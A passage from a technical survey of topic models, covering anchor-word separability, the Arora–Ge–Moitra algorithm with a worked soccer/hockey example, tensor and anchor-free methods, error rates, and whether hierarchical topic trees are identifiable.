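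They applied it to a study by Hansen, McMahon and Prat of the committee that sets US interest rates. In October 1993, the Federal Reserve decided to release transcripts of the committee's meetings, and the study asked how this changed the discussion. One measure was the Herfindahl index, which is higher when a few topics dominate:

| | Estimated change in the index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LDA prior | 31% | 29% to 33% |
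| All compatible priors | 23% to 32% | 19% to 35% |

The direction of the change does not depend on the prior, but the standard interval makes the result look about four times as precise as it is. Some other quantities from the same transcripts were less robust.

A similar check on a topic tree would be to refit it under many priors and report which branches always appear. Blei and colleagues and Adams and colleagues fitted each of their published trees under a single choice of priors, so a reader cannot tell which branches would also appear under a different choice.

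## Anchor words and provable recovery of flat topics, from 2012

Requiring every topic to have an anchor word lets us choose among equally good sets of topics without a prior. Starting in 2012, theoretical computer scientists proved that an efficient algorithm can recover the topics of a flat model under this assumption, given enough documents.

### Separability

This assumption is called separability. In *A fast algorithm with minimax optimal guarantees for topic models* (2018), Bing, Bunea and Wegkamp credit it to David Donoho and Victoria Stodden, who asked in 2003 when a nonnegative matrix has only one factorization into nonnegative parts. In the topic matrix $A$, word $j$ is an anchor word for topic $k$ if $A_{jk} > 0$ and $A_{j\ell} = 0$ for every other topic $\ell$. Ke and colleagues suggest "gunshot" for crime and "Nasdaq" for finance. An anchor word can be rare. Most finance articles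 may not contain "Nasdaq", but any article that does must draw on the finance topic.

Anchor words simplify the factorization $P = A\Theta$ because the row of $P$ for an anchor word is a multiple of one row of $\Theta$. The word's probability in each document is proportional to the document's share of the word's topic. An analyst who knew the anchor words could therefore get each row of $\Theta$ from $P$, up to scale, and then solve for $A$.

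*Learning Topic Models — Going beyond SVD* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2012) used this idea to give the first efficient algorithm with a guarantee for documents that mix topics. Earlier methods with guarantees either allowed only one topic per document or recovered only the space that the topics span. Finding the most likely topics is NP-hard even with two topics, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

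### The algorithm on a small example

Because word frequencies in short documents are so noisy, the algorithm counts pairs of words, which it can average over all documents. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2012), in *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees*, gave the version that people use. It has five steps:

1. Build the co-occurrence matrix $Q$. Its entry $Q_{ij}$ is the probability that two words drawn from the same document are $i$ and then $j$.
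2. Divide each row of $Q$ by its sum. Row $i$ then gives the distribution of the second word when the first is $i$.
3. Find the $K$ rows that are corners of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the rows. The words for these rows are the anchor words.
4. Write every other row as a weighted average of the anchor rows.
5. Use Bayes' rule to turn the weights into topics.

Steps 3 and 4 work because the first word of a pair gives information about the second only through the first word's topic. An anchor word identifies its topic with certainty. Any other word $i$ can come from more than one topic, so its row is an average of the anchor rows with weights $p(\text{topic } k \mid \text{word } i)$.

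Take a vocabulary of "pitch", "puck", "team" and "season". Let the soccer topic be (0.5, 0, 0.3, 0.2) and the hockey topic (0, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4). The two topics are equally common overall, and two words from one document share a topic 80% of the time. With unlimited data, steps 1 and 2 give:

| First word | Its probability | Then "pitch" | Then "puck" | Then "team" | Then "season" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
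| pitch | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| puck | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| team | 0.20 | 0.325 | 0.175 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| season | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

The algorithm finds corners greedily. It starts with the row farthest from the origin, here "puck", then takes the row farthest from that one, "pitch". With more topics, it would keep adding the row farthest from the line, plane or higher-dimensional space through the corners it had already found.

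The "team" row is 3/4 of the "pitch" row plus 1/4 of the "puck" row, and the "season" row is 1/3 of the "pitch" row plus 2/3 of the "puck" row. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the word's probability. For soccer, this gives 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 for "pitch", 0 for "puck", 0.20 × 3/4 = 0.15 for "team" and 0.30 × 1/3 = 0.10 for "season". Dividing these by their sum, 0.5, gives the original topic, (0.5, 0, 0.3, 0.2).

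The algorithm can also recover how often topics share documents. If $R = \mathbb{E}[\theta\theta^\top]$, so that $R_{k\ell}$ is the probability that two words of a document come from topics $k$ and $\ell$, then

$$Q = A R A^\top,$$

and knowing $Q$ and $A$ determines $R$.

An example with two topics makes the anchor-word assumption look safer than it is. In *On the Testability of the Anchor-Words Assumption in Topic Models*, Freyaldenhoven, Ke and colleagues (2025) prove that with two topics a factorization with anchor words always exists, because the rows lie on a line segment whose two ends can serve as anchor words. If hockey articles sometimes used "pitch", the algorithm would still return "pitch" as an anchor word, and the topics it recovered would be wrong but fit the data perfectly. With three or more topics, the hull can have more corners than there are topics, so the data can contradict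 the assumption.

### What the guarantee requires

The theorem of Arora, Ge and Moitra states that the algorithm recovers every entry of $A$ to within an error $\epsilon$ if the number of documents is at least of the order of

$$\max\left\{ \frac{a^4 K^6 \log V}{\epsilon^2 p^6 \gamma^2 N},\ \frac{a^2 K^4 \log K}{\gamma^2} \right\}.$$

Here $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $N$ is the number of words per document, which can be as small as two. Each topic must have an anchor word with probability at least $p$. The number $a$ is the ratio between the average shares of the most and least common topics, and $\gamma$ measures how far $R$ is from being singular.

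Halving the error requires four times as many documents. Halving $p$ multiplies the first term by 64, and an anchor word with probability 1% contributes a factor of a trillion. No one could collect that many documents, so the theorem is valuable because it shows that the requirement grows only polynomially. Arora and colleagues describe these sample-size bounds as weak, and their experiments needed far fewer documents.

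Topics may be correlated, and the topic proportions need not follow a Dirichlet distribution. The condition on $\gamma$ excludes only extreme cases, such as two topics that always appear in the same ratio. The normalized rows of their anchor words would then be identical, and no algorithm could separate the topics from pairs of words, so separability alone is not enough. Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama (2015), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions and a Provably Efficient Algorithm*, worked out the exact conditions for discovering separable topics.

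The guarantee therefore covers the sub-topics of pachinko allocation but not the super-topics above them. Arora, Ge and Moitra point out that two different settings of the model's parameters can generate the same distribution of topic proportions, so even perfect knowledge of the sub-topics and how they occur together would not determine the super-topics.

### Speed and accuracy against Gibbs sampling

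The original algorithm was too slow to use because it solved a separate optimization problem for every word in the vocabulary to test whether that word's row was a corner. It also inverted a matrix to recover the topics, which magnified noise and sometimes produced negative probabilities. The greedy search above replaced the first step, and the weighted averages replaced the second.

Arora and colleagues compared the new version with Gibbs sampling on 295,000 *New York Times* articles and 1,100 NIPS abstracts. They also fitted 100 topics to each collection by Gibbs sampling and generated artificial documents from them, so that the true topics would be known. On the artificial abstracts, the anchor-word algorithm took between 33 and 50 seconds for every collection size they tried, while the time for Gibbs sampling grew in proportion to the number of documents. They reported that the algorithm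 was at least ten times faster overall.

Gibbs sampling was more accurate on small collections, and the anchor-word algorithm was more accurate on large ones. On the artificial abstracts, the anchor-word algorithm did poorly with few documents and matched or beat Gibbs sampling only from about 40,000 documents, many more than the 1,100 real abstracts.

Some error remained even when the researchers supplied the exact matrix $Q$, which simulates having infinitely many documents, because the fitted topics lacked exact anchor words. When they added an artificial anchor word to each topic, the error fell to almost zero. However, they made each added word as probable as the topic's most frequent word, and real anchor words are seldom that common.

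They then made topics correlated within groups of ten. All the methods became less accurate, though Gibbs sampling declined less than the original algorithm, and all of them improved with more documents. With the exact $Q$, the error was the same as without correlation. This agrees with the theorem, in which correlation increases the number of documents needed but does not prevent recovery.

Gibbs sampling predicted held-out text best on the real documents, but its margin was small compared with the variation between documents. The anchor-word topics had higher coherence but shared more top words with each other. Their words were also more specific. For example, a baseball topic included the Anaheim Angels where the matching Gibbs topic had "pitch".

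### Weaker conditions on words and documents

Most of the later conditions are easiest to see with three topics. Each word can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners are the topics, with its position showing how its use divides among them. An anchor word is at a corner, a word that two topics share is on the edge between them, and a word that all three share is inside.

In 2015, Rong Ge and James Zou proposed subset separability, which Chen and colleagues list among the generalizations of separability. In the triangle, it replaces words at the corners with words along the edges. If each edge has at least two distinct words, those words determine its line, and any two of these lines meet at a corner. So "team" and "season" could help locate soccer even though they also appear in hockey. But the algorithm has to discover which words share an edge and estimate the edge's position from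 noisy points, which is harder than looking for extreme points.

The sufficiently scattered condition, a different relaxation, concerns the hull of all the words. *Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling* (Huang, Fu and Sidiropoulos, 2016) requires the hull to contain the circle inscribed in the triangle, with a further technical requirement on where the two touch the boundary. Separability would require the hull to fill the whole triangle. Six words are enough if every ordered pair of topics has a word that divides its use 75% to 25% between them. The smaller share must stay below one third, or the hull cuts into the circle.

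The condition still depends on exact zeros. The circle touches every edge, so there must be words on every edge, which means each topic must lack some words entirely. But a word absent from one topic out of 50 is much easier to find than a word absent from 49.

Huang and colleagues choose the topics by minimizing the determinant of $R$ among all factorizations $Q = ARA^\top$, which favours topics that are as far apart as the data allow. The problem is not convex, so a search can stop at a local minimum. Their algorithm breaks the minimization into small linear problems and usually needed no more than five rounds.

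Chen and colleagues place the same condition on the documents instead of the words. With three topics, six documents are enough if each mixes only a main topic and a minor one, the minor topic makes up less than a third of the document, and every such pairing occurs. Their rule of choosing the smallest figure that encloses the documents then has only one answer. In a simulation, their method recovered three topics from six well-scattered documents but failed on 1,000 documents bunched in the middle of the triangle.

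For the three sports documents whose topics were not identifiable, Huang and colleagues' rule and the anchor-word requirement both select the pure pair, whereas the smallest-figure rule gives a different result.

### Triples of words

In 2012, Animashree Anandkumar and colleagues removed the need for anchor words by counting triples. If every document had one topic, and topic $k$ had an overall share $\pi_k$, the probability of drawing the words $u$, $v$ and $w$ from one document would be

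$$T(u,v,w) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \phi_k(u)\,\phi_k(v)\,\phi_k(w).$$

This three-way table, or tensor, determines the topics $\phi_k$ if they are linearly independent. The corresponding table for pairs is a matrix, and many different sets of vectors can produce the same matrix.

LDA documents mix topics, but a correction for the Dirichlet distribution recovers the same tensor. Do, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Dirichlet moment tensors and the correspondence between admixture and mixture*, restate it and extend it to larger groups of words. Write $P_{uvw}$, $P_{uv}$ and $P_u$ for the probabilities of triples, pairs and single words, and $\alpha_0$ for the sum of the Dirichlet parameters. Then

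$$T(u,v,w) = \tfrac{(\alpha_0+1)(\alpha_0+2)}{2} P_{uvw} - \tfrac{\alpha_0(\alpha_0+1)}{2}\left(P_{uv}P_w + P_{uw}P_v + P_{vw}P_u\right) + \alpha_0^2 P_u P_v P_w.$$

As $\alpha_0$ approaches zero, each document comes to have a single topic and the correction disappears.

Linear independence is a much weaker condition than separability, but the method needs more data, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words has a hundred million ordered pairs and a trillion triples. The correction also requires the Dirichlet form. It fails for correlated topics such as politics and economics. *Efficient Topic Model Estimation under Heavy-Tailed Document Lengths* (2026) still describes tensor methods as sensitive to this assumption, though newer versions permit more realistic dependence between topics. (Other researchers later applied tensor decomposition recursively to build topic trees.)

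Do and colleagues also calculate how long documents must be for LDA to be identifiable when the analyst knows $\alpha_0$ and the number of topics:

| Condition on the $K$ topics | Words per document that suffice |
|---|---|
| Each has an anchor word | 2 |
| Linearly independent | 3 |
| All different | $2K - 1$ |

### More topics than words

The last row of this table also covers overcomplete models, which have more topics than words in the vocabulary. These models cannot have an anchor word for every topic, and their topics cannot be linearly independent. For example, a model with a two-word vocabulary could have the topics (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The third topic is the average of the first two, but documents of five words are still enough to identify all three if the topic proportions follow a Dirichlet distribution with a known $\alpha_0$.

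In *When Are Overcomplete Topic Models Identifiable?* (2013), Anandkumar and colleagues replaced the Dirichlet assumption with topic persistence, which means that a document keeps the same topic for several consecutive words before drawing a new one. Pairs of neighbouring words then act as a larger vocabulary. In the example, the topics' probabilities for the four possible pairs are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which are linearly independent even though the original topics are not.

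The result allows correlated topics, but it requires the order of the words, which ordinary topic models discard, and a sparse pattern in which each topic can be matched with a different combination of words. Ordinary text probably satisfies persistence only roughly, because function words interrupt any run of words on one subject.

### How quickly the error shrinks

A condition can make topics identifiable and still leave them very hard to estimate. The known rates for $D$ documents of $N$ words each, with the vocabulary and number of topics fixed, differ widely:

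| Condition | Must the analyst know the distribution of $\theta$? | Error shrinks like |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor words | no | $1/\sqrt{ND}$ |
| Sufficiently scattered documents | no | $\sqrt{\log(\max(N,D))/N}$ |
| Linearly independent topics, at least three words per document | yes | $1/\sqrt{D}$ |
| No such condition, at least two words per document | yes | $1/D^{1/4}$ |

With anchor words, every additional word helps about equally, whether it comes from a longer document or a new one. Bing and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no method can have an error much smaller than

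$$\sqrt{\frac{K\,(|I_{\max}| + |J|)}{ND}},$$

where $|J|$ is the number of words that are not anchor words and $|I_{\max}|$ is the largest number of anchor words in one topic. The error here is the sum over all words for the worst-estimated topic, so it is at most 2. Without the unknown constant, 20 topics, 10,000 words and 100,000 documents of 300 words give about 0.08. Under further conditions, their method comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit. It also infers the number of topics, which most anchor-word algorithms require in advance.

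The second row has a more serious problem, because its bound does not shrink as documents are added. Chen and colleagues explain that anchor words turn the task into a search, since the corners are among the observed points. Without anchor words, the method must estimate a region's boundary from noisy points, some of which lie outside it. In one dimension, even with Gaussian noise of known size, the best possible boundary error is of order $1/\sqrt{\log D}$. Going from a thousand documents to a million reduces that error by only 29%, while an error of order $1/\sqrt{D}$ would fall by 97%. Chen and colleagues leave open whether another method could improve on their bound.

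Knowing the distribution of $\theta$ makes estimation easier again. Wang (2017), in *Convergence Rates of Latent Topic Models Under Relaxed Identifiability Conditions*, proved the rate in the last row, which holds even for overcomplete models. At this rate, halving the error takes 16 times as many documents, compared with four times for linearly independent topics. The estimate may converge to any of a finite number of topic sets that cannot be told apart using the data. Do and colleagues found the same slow rate when the analyst fits more topics than exist.

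These two studies assume that every topic gives every word a positive probability, which excludes anchor words. With two-word documents and three topics, one can then move topic 1 slightly toward topic 2 and away from topic 3, make matching moves in the other topics, and barely change the frequencies of word pairs. Wang shows that this rules out the $1/\sqrt{D}$ rate. An anchor word for topic 3 would make the move impossible, because the word has zero probability in topic 1 and the move would make that probability negative.

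### Do real collections have anchor words?

In *Learning Topic Models — Provably and Efficiently*, a later account of their algorithm, Arora and colleagues report that models fitted to real collections contain many anchor words, such as "401k", an American retirement account, for the topic of personal finance. But in LDA these can only be near-anchor words, because its topics contain no exact zeros. A finite collection also cannot show whether a word's probability in a topic is zero or one in a billion.

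Large vocabularies make near-anchor words likely. Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama (2015) state the general claim in their title, *Most large topic models are approximately separable*. A rough calculation supports it for small numbers of topics. Suppose each topic uses a random tenth of a 10,000-word vocabulary. With ten topics, a word from one of them is absent from the other nine with probability $0.9^9$, or 39%, so each topic has nearly 400 anchor words. With 50 topics, each has about six, and with 100 topics, most have none. Real topics are less favourable than random ones because related topics share vocabulary.

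Comparisons on news articles suggest that the anchor-word assumption can make results worse. Huang and colleagues compared their anchor-free method with four anchor-word algorithms on 9,394 articles from the TDT2 collection, each with a single human-assigned category. With five topics, grouping the articles by their estimated topic proportions matched the human categories 92% of the time for the anchor-free method and 62% to 64% for the others. With 25 topics, the anchor-free method matched 74% of the time and the others at most 47%.

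In one run, the algorithm of Arora and colleagues chose "predicts", "slipping", "cleansing", "strangled" and "tenday" as anchor words. Two of its five topics were about the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal, and none was about a school shooting, which was a topic the anchor-free method found. These anchor words are rare and co-occur with other words in unusual patterns, so a search for extreme points tends to select them. On Reuters articles, the anchor-free method again grouped documents best, but one of the anchor-word algorithms produced more coherent topics.

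Statisticians still rely on anchor words. *Optimal Demixing of Nonparametric Densities* (2026) uses Topic-SCORE, a method that finds the corners from the leading singular vectors of the word frequencies and needs an anchor word for every topic. *Testing Hypotheses of Covariate Effects on Topics of Discourse* (2025) instead imposes anchor words as a constraint on the fit, without assuming that the collection has them.

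Freyaldenhoven and colleagues object to treating the assumption as a harmless convention, because some collections contradict it. They find that a randomly generated matrix $P$ seldom has a factorization with anchor words when there are more than two topics but fewer topics than words or documents. They developed a statistical test of whether a collection could have come from topics with anchor words. The test measures how closely the rows of $P$ can be rebuilt from one another under constraints that allow an exact reconstruction only if such a factorization exists.

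They applied the test to transcripts of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, split into discussions of the economy and of policy strategy. The test did not reject the anchor-word assumption for the economic discussion, where the estimated anchor words made good topic labels. It rejected the assumption at the 5% level for the policy discussion, where the estimated anchor words were hard to interpret.

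The test uses a cautious threshold, so the first result is only weak evidence that the economic discussion has anchor words. The rejection is stronger evidence against anchor words, but it depends on the rest of the topic model and the number of topics being correct. A collection with more topics than the researchers allowed could fail the test even if every topic had an anchor word.

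## Whether nested topics can have anchor words

The guarantees for anchor words apply to a flat list of topics, but that list could include every node of a tree, parents included. The topic matrix $A$ then has one column per node, and an anchor word for sports is a word that no other node uses, not even its children soccer and hockey. There seems to be no published theorem that gives anchor-word conditions for topic trees. In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had explored whether a topic hierarchy is identifiable. Much of the answer still follows from the definitions through short hand calculations.

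### Mixture parents

A mixture parent is a weighted average of its children, so it lies inside their convex hull and can't be a corner. With two children, it lies on the line between them. It also has no anchor word, because any word with positive probability in the parent must have positive probability in at least one child. If sports is a mixture of soccer and hockey, for example, every word in sports is also in soccer or hockey.

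When a parent topic is a mixture of its children, neither the parent nor the children have anchor words. If sports is an equal mixture of soccer and one other topic, and "pitch" has probability 0.5 under soccer, then it has probability at least 0.25 under sports. "Pitch" therefore has a positive entry in two columns and is an anchor word for neither topic. Adding one such parent to the list of topics breaks separability for its whole branch.

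The solution is to list only the leaves as topics. In this kind of tree the leaves supply all the words, so their columns fully describe the documents. The anchor-word algorithm recovers the leaves if each has an anchor word, meaning one that no other leaf uses, and if their proportions vary enough across documents. Once someone has decided which leaves belong to a parent, the parent is a simple average of those leaves.

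The topic matrix $A$ cannot determine how to group the leaf topics. For example, four leaves (soccer, hockey, baking and grilling) can be split into two pairs in three ways. All three trees have the same four columns in $A$, and with the same topic proportions they give every document the same word probabilities. Any evidence for one pairing must come from the proportions, which the algorithm summarizes in the matrix $R = \mathbb{E}[\theta\theta^\top]$.

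Under flat LDA, $R$ contains no such evidence. Arora, Ge and Moitra give the entries for a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha_k$ that sum to $\alpha_0$. Dividing each off-diagonal entry by the average shares of its two topics gives

$$\frac{R_{k\ell}}{\mathbb{E}[\theta_k]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_\ell]} = \frac{\alpha_k\alpha_\ell}{\alpha_0(\alpha_0+1)} \cdot \frac{\alpha_0^2}{\alpha_k\alpha_\ell} = \frac{\alpha_0}{\alpha_0+1},$$

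which is the same for every pair. No two topics occur together more than their overall frequencies imply, so the three trees remain tied however many documents there are.

Now suppose instead that half the documents mix only soccer and hockey, the other half mix only baking and grilling, and all splits are equally likely. The probability that two words from one document come from a given pair of topics, in that order, is:

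| | Soccer, hockey | Soccer, baking | Soccer, grilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat LDA with every $\alpha_k = 1$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Documents about either sports or food | 0.083 | 0 | 0 |

In the second case, the pairing means only that the topics share documents, as with the super-topics of pachinko allocation. An analyst could also pair the leaves with the most similar vocabulary, but this would add a definition of similarity that is not part of how the documents are generated.

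### Shared-vocabulary parents

In hierarchical LDA a parent has words of its own, so it can have an anchor word. For example, "game" is an anchor word for sports if every other node, including soccer and hockey, gives it zero probability. This condition is stricter than in a flat model. Arora, Ge and Moitra suggest "soccer" as a possible anchor word for sports, which makes sense if there is only one topic about sports, but in a tree with a soccer topic the word presumably belongs to that topic. An anchor word for sports must then be a word that appears in soccer articles but that the soccer topic never produces.

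"Game" stops being an anchor word if the soccer topic also uses it. Suppose sports is entirely "game", hockey is entirely "puck", and soccer is 25% "game" and 75% "pitch". An article that is half sports and half soccer contains 62.5% "game" and 37.5% "pitch". If these three words are the whole vocabulary, the algorithm still picks "game" as an anchor word. It produces a soccer topic without "game" and attributes 62.5% of the article to sports. This result fits the word frequencies perfectly, even though the soccer topic and the shares are wrong.

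Parent topics with many descendants are the least likely to have anchor words. If a parent has 1,000 words and each descendant also uses each word with probability one half, independently, about 250 words remain exclusive to the parent when it has two descendants, and about one when it has ten. The root may be an exception if it holds nearly all the function words, which would then be unusually common anchor words.

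Hierarchical LDA makes the anchor-word condition look easier to meet than it probably is. Blei and colleagues draw the topics of all nodes independently, so the prior doesn't make a topic such as soccer resemble its parent. As in a flat model, a large vocabulary then makes near-anchor words likely under the prior alone. Finding them for parent topics in a fitted tree is therefore weak evidence that the collection has them.

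In *Sparse topic modeling via spectral decomposition and thresholding*, Tran, Liu and Donnat (2023) expect reliance on the separability assumption to be less of a concern for research papers, which use specialized words, than for high school essays, whose topics overlap and use generic vocabulary. In a topic tree, parent topics have the more generic vocabulary, so the assumption is probably least safe for them.

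### Why the shares must vary

Even if every node has an anchor word, the topics may not be identifiable. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Novel Word Detection in Separable Topic Models* (Ding, Ishwar and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with three topics in which the third topic's share is always the average of the other two. A word exclusive to the third topic can then have the same frequencies as a word that the first two topics share. Two different topic matrices fit the documents equally well, and both are separable.

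Fixed shares produce this situation in a tree. If every article takes half its words from sports and half from soccer or hockey, the share of sports always equals the combined share of its children. Let the three topics consist only of "game", "pitch" and "puck", and let half the articles be about each sport. Given the first word of a pair, the second is "game", "pitch" or "puck" with these probabilities:

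| First word | Shares fixed at one half | All splits equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| game | (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.67, 0.17, 0.17) |
| pitch | (0.50, 0.50, 0) | (0.33, 0.67, 0) |
| puck | (0.50, 0, 0.50) | (0.33, 0, 0.67) |

When the shares are fixed, the "game" row is exactly halfway between the other two, so it isn't a corner, even though "game" is an anchor word by definition. When the shares vary, all three rows are corners.

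The 2013 paper proves that no algorithm can reliably find all the anchor words if one topic's row of $R$, suitably normalized, is an average of the others. Recovering the topics themselves requires a slightly stronger condition, affine independence, which Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama (2015) prove is necessary and sufficient. Affine independence holds whenever $R$ has full rank.

Consider a tree with seven nodes: a root, two middle nodes and four leaves. Each document follows one path, so three of its seven proportions are positive. The rank of $R$ is the number of linearly independent vectors $\theta$ that the documents can have:

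- **Fixed shares:** There are only four possible vectors, one per path. They are independent because each includes a different leaf, so the rank is 4.
- **Only the root's share varies:** If the middle node and the leaf divide the rest in a fixed ratio, the rank is 5. The root becomes distinguishable, but the middle nodes do not.
- **All shares vary freely:** Each path has three independent vectors, and combining them isolates each of its nodes. The rank is 7.

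With rank 4, each path has a single word distribution and the collection looks like four clusters. A parent topic cannot be distinguished from its children using the documents, whatever words the topics contain.

Real settings can come close to this case. Under the strong prior that Blei and colleagues used in their journal experiments, the squared difference between the middle node's share and the leaf's averages about 1/400, compared with 1/6 if all splits are equally likely. $R$ has rank 7 but is close to having rank 4, so the anchor-word guarantee requires far more documents. (The 1/400 describes the prior. The abstracts themselves may vary more.)

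If every node has an anchor word and $R$ has full rank, the algorithm recovers $R$ along with the topics. When each document follows one path, an entry of $R$ is positive only if its two topics are on the same path. In the seven-node tree, the root shares documents with six other topics, a middle node with three and a leaf with two. The pattern of zeros therefore gives the members of every path. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that these sets determine the tree if every parent has at least two children. Under these strict conditions, pairs of words are enough to identify the topics, links and levels. If documents mix several paths, the zeros can disappear and this argument fails.

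### Parents without anchor words

Relaxations of separability differ in how much they help with nested topics. *Intersecting Faces* (Ge and Zou, 2015) shows that subset separability holds exactly when, for any two topics, each uses some word that the other lacks. This condition fails when a parent topic that is a mixture of its children is listed beside them, because no child has a word that the parent lacks. The sufficiently scattered condition fails there too, because Huang and colleagues prove that it requires linearly independent topics, and such a parent is a linear combination of its children.

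A parent topic that shares its vocabulary with its children can pass Ge and Zou's test without an anchor word. Suppose that sports and soccer both use "game", while sports and hockey both use "season". Neither word is exclusive to sports, but sports is the only topic that uses both. Sports can therefore pass even though soccer also uses "game", provided that soccer lacks at least one sports word.

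Ge and Zou's algorithm finds the parent where the sports–soccer and sports–hockey edges of the topic triangle meet. It requires each edge to have a word that lies between others on the same edge. Its guaranteed noise tolerance also shrinks with the fourth power of a number that measures how far the topics' rows are from linear dependence. When parents and children have nearly fixed shares, both this number and the tolerance are close to zero.

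If no set of words identifies a topic, scattered documents may still do so, but the condition that Chen and colleagues place on documents is hard to meet in one-path trees. With three topics, the convex hull of the documents must contain the circle inscribed in the triangle whose corners are the topics. Here every article lies on the sports–soccer edge or the sports–hockey edge. The hull reaches the middle of the third edge, where the circle touches it, only if some articles take all their words from soccer and others take all theirs from hockey. It covers the part of the circle nearest sports only if at least one article takes at least two thirds of its words from sports. A root topic full of function words makes the condition impossible to meet, because every document uses the root.

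The positions of long documents can also reveal a parent topic that has no anchor word. Soccer articles lie along one line and hockey articles along another, and the lines cross at the sports topic. These positions don't determine the two child topics, because each could be anywhere on its line beyond the last article, as long as no word probability becomes negative. If the topic shares cover the whole path, as the Dirichlet distribution of Chakraborty and colleagues allows, some articles come arbitrarily close to each child, so the children can be found too.

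### Conditions for one layer at a time

The nearest published results for hierarchies treat the topics of one layer as the observations for the next. Anandkumar, Hsu and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Topic Models and Latent Bayesian Networks Under Expansion Constraints*, replace anchor words with a requirement on how many words topics use. For every group $S$ of two or more topics,

$$|N(S)| \ge |S| + d_{\max},$$

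where $N(S)$ is the set of words that the group uses and $d_{\max}$ is the number of words in the largest topic. Topics may be correlated in any way that leaves $R$ with full rank, and the nonzero probabilities must avoid special coincidences.

The expansion condition does not suit a shared-vocabulary tree in which every node counts as a topic. If the root uses 5,000 words and two leaves use 1,000 each, the condition requires the leaves to use at least 5,002 different words between them, but they use at most 2,000. The condition works better when upper nodes have no words of their own. Anandkumar and colleagues first recover the lowest topics and their $R$, then apply the method to $R$ to find the layer above, and repeat this for each higher layer. In a full tree, where every parent has the same number of children, two children per parent are enough to satisfy the expansion condition, but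 a further condition on rank requires three.

When the method moves up a layer, it assumes that the children's deviations from what their parents predict are uncorrelated. Topic proportions sum to one, so if soccer gets more than its parent predicts, some other topic must get less. The result therefore covers hierarchies of linear variables but does not directly cover topic trees.

*Bayesian Pyramids* (2021) proves a similar result for several layers of discrete hidden variables, again working from the bottom up. Each hidden variable needs at least three children that have no other parent, and these children play the same role as a topic's anchor words. In a tree, no child has a second parent, so each hidden variable just needs at least three children.

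Four leaves in two pairs do not meet this condition, but the pairing may still be recoverable, because the condition is sufficient and may not be necessary. In the example with sports and food documents, the pairs were clear in $R$. The theorem would also need adapting to apply to topic trees, since a topic's share of a document varies continuously.

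## Hierarchies built by splitting and matching topics, from 2013

The models so far assume that a tree or graph of topics generated the documents. Other methods don't assume this, and instead build a hierarchy by repeatedly splitting the documents, linking flat topic models of different sizes, or grouping words that occur together. Since these methods return a hierarchy for any collection, we need further evidence that the hierarchy is meaningful.

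### Splitting the documents in two

Kuang and Park (2013), in *Fast Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Hierarchical Document Clustering*, approximate the word-by-document matrix by a product $WH$ with only two columns in $W$. Each column is a topic once its entries are scaled to sum to one. Each document goes to the topic with the larger weight in its column of $H$, which divides the collection in two. The algorithm then grows a binary tree:

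1. Make a trial split of every current leaf and score it.
2. Carry out the split with the highest score.
3. Repeat until the tree has a chosen number of leaves, or until no leaf scores above a threshold.

The score compares a leaf's ranked word list with those of its two potential children. It is high if the leaf's top words rank high in one child and low in the other. It is low if both children rank the same words at the top. In the paper's example, a leaf with "shares", "stock" and "company" would split into a child with "shares" and "stock" and a child with "acquisition" and "terms". If one child is at most a ninth of the other's size and scores below the current leaves, the algorithm treats its documents as outliers, sets them aside and tries the split again. After three failures, it puts them back and never splits that leaf.

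With only two topics, finding a document's weights takes almost no computation. The algorithm solves an ordinary least-squares problem, and if a weight comes out negative, it keeps whichever single topic fits better. On 764,751 Reuters articles, the whole procedure took about 7 minutes, compared with 6.5 hours for a flat factorization. With an older rank-two algorithm, the same procedure took 12.5 minutes, so most of the saving came from splitting into two topics at a time.

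The clusters matched human categories better than those from flat factorization, especially at the deeper levels of the human hierarchy. They also had the highest topic coherence on three of five collections when there were many clusters. The software page, *Hierarchical rank-2 NMF*, describes the method as about 20 times faster than LDA with comparable quality.

However, Kuang and Park scored the leaves at each stage as a flat clustering, so these results don't test the links between parents and children. Those links don't matter in *DC-NMF*, where Du, Kuang and colleagues build the same kind of tree only to find a good starting point for a flat factorization.

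### Why an easy split can give the wrong tree

A rank-two split has a simple geometry if each document is drawn as an arrow from the origin, with its word frequencies as coordinates. If the matrix has rank two, all the arrows lie in one plane and form a flat cone. Gillis, Kuang and Park (2013), in *Hierarchical Clustering of Hyperspectral Images using Rank-Two Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, explain that such a cone always has two extreme directions, and that every document is a nonnegative combination of them. If each document's frequencies sum to one, the documents lie on a line segment and the algorithm only has to find its ends. A three-dimensional cone can have four edges, so three directions may not be enough to produce every document.

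An exact solution always exists at rank two, but it may not be unique, as the blended and pure pairs of sports topics showed. In that example, Gillis and colleagues' method of taking the most extreme documents as the topics gives the same answer as the smallest-figure rule.

Collections with more than two topics are also harder to split, because the first split has to work with a rank-two approximation. Gillis and colleagues studied images whose pixels mix materials much as documents mix topics. They warn that if a material lies midway between the two extremes, a cut at equal weights will probably divide its pixels between the two branches. Their algorithm moves the cut to where there are few pixels while keeping the branches balanced. However, they call the result very sensitive to where the cut falls. Later splits work inside one branch, so they cannot reunite a divided group.

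The first split can also miss the main division in the data. Suppose a collection has 400 articles on soccer, 300 on hockey, 200 on baking and 100 on grilling. Let all articles on one subject have the same word vector, scaled to length one, and let sports and food share no words. The overlap within each pair of subjects, measured by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, is either 0.1 or 0.5. The squared errors of two possible factorizations are:

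| Overlap within each pair | Topics for soccer and hockey | One topic for sports, one for food |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 300 | 387 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 233 |
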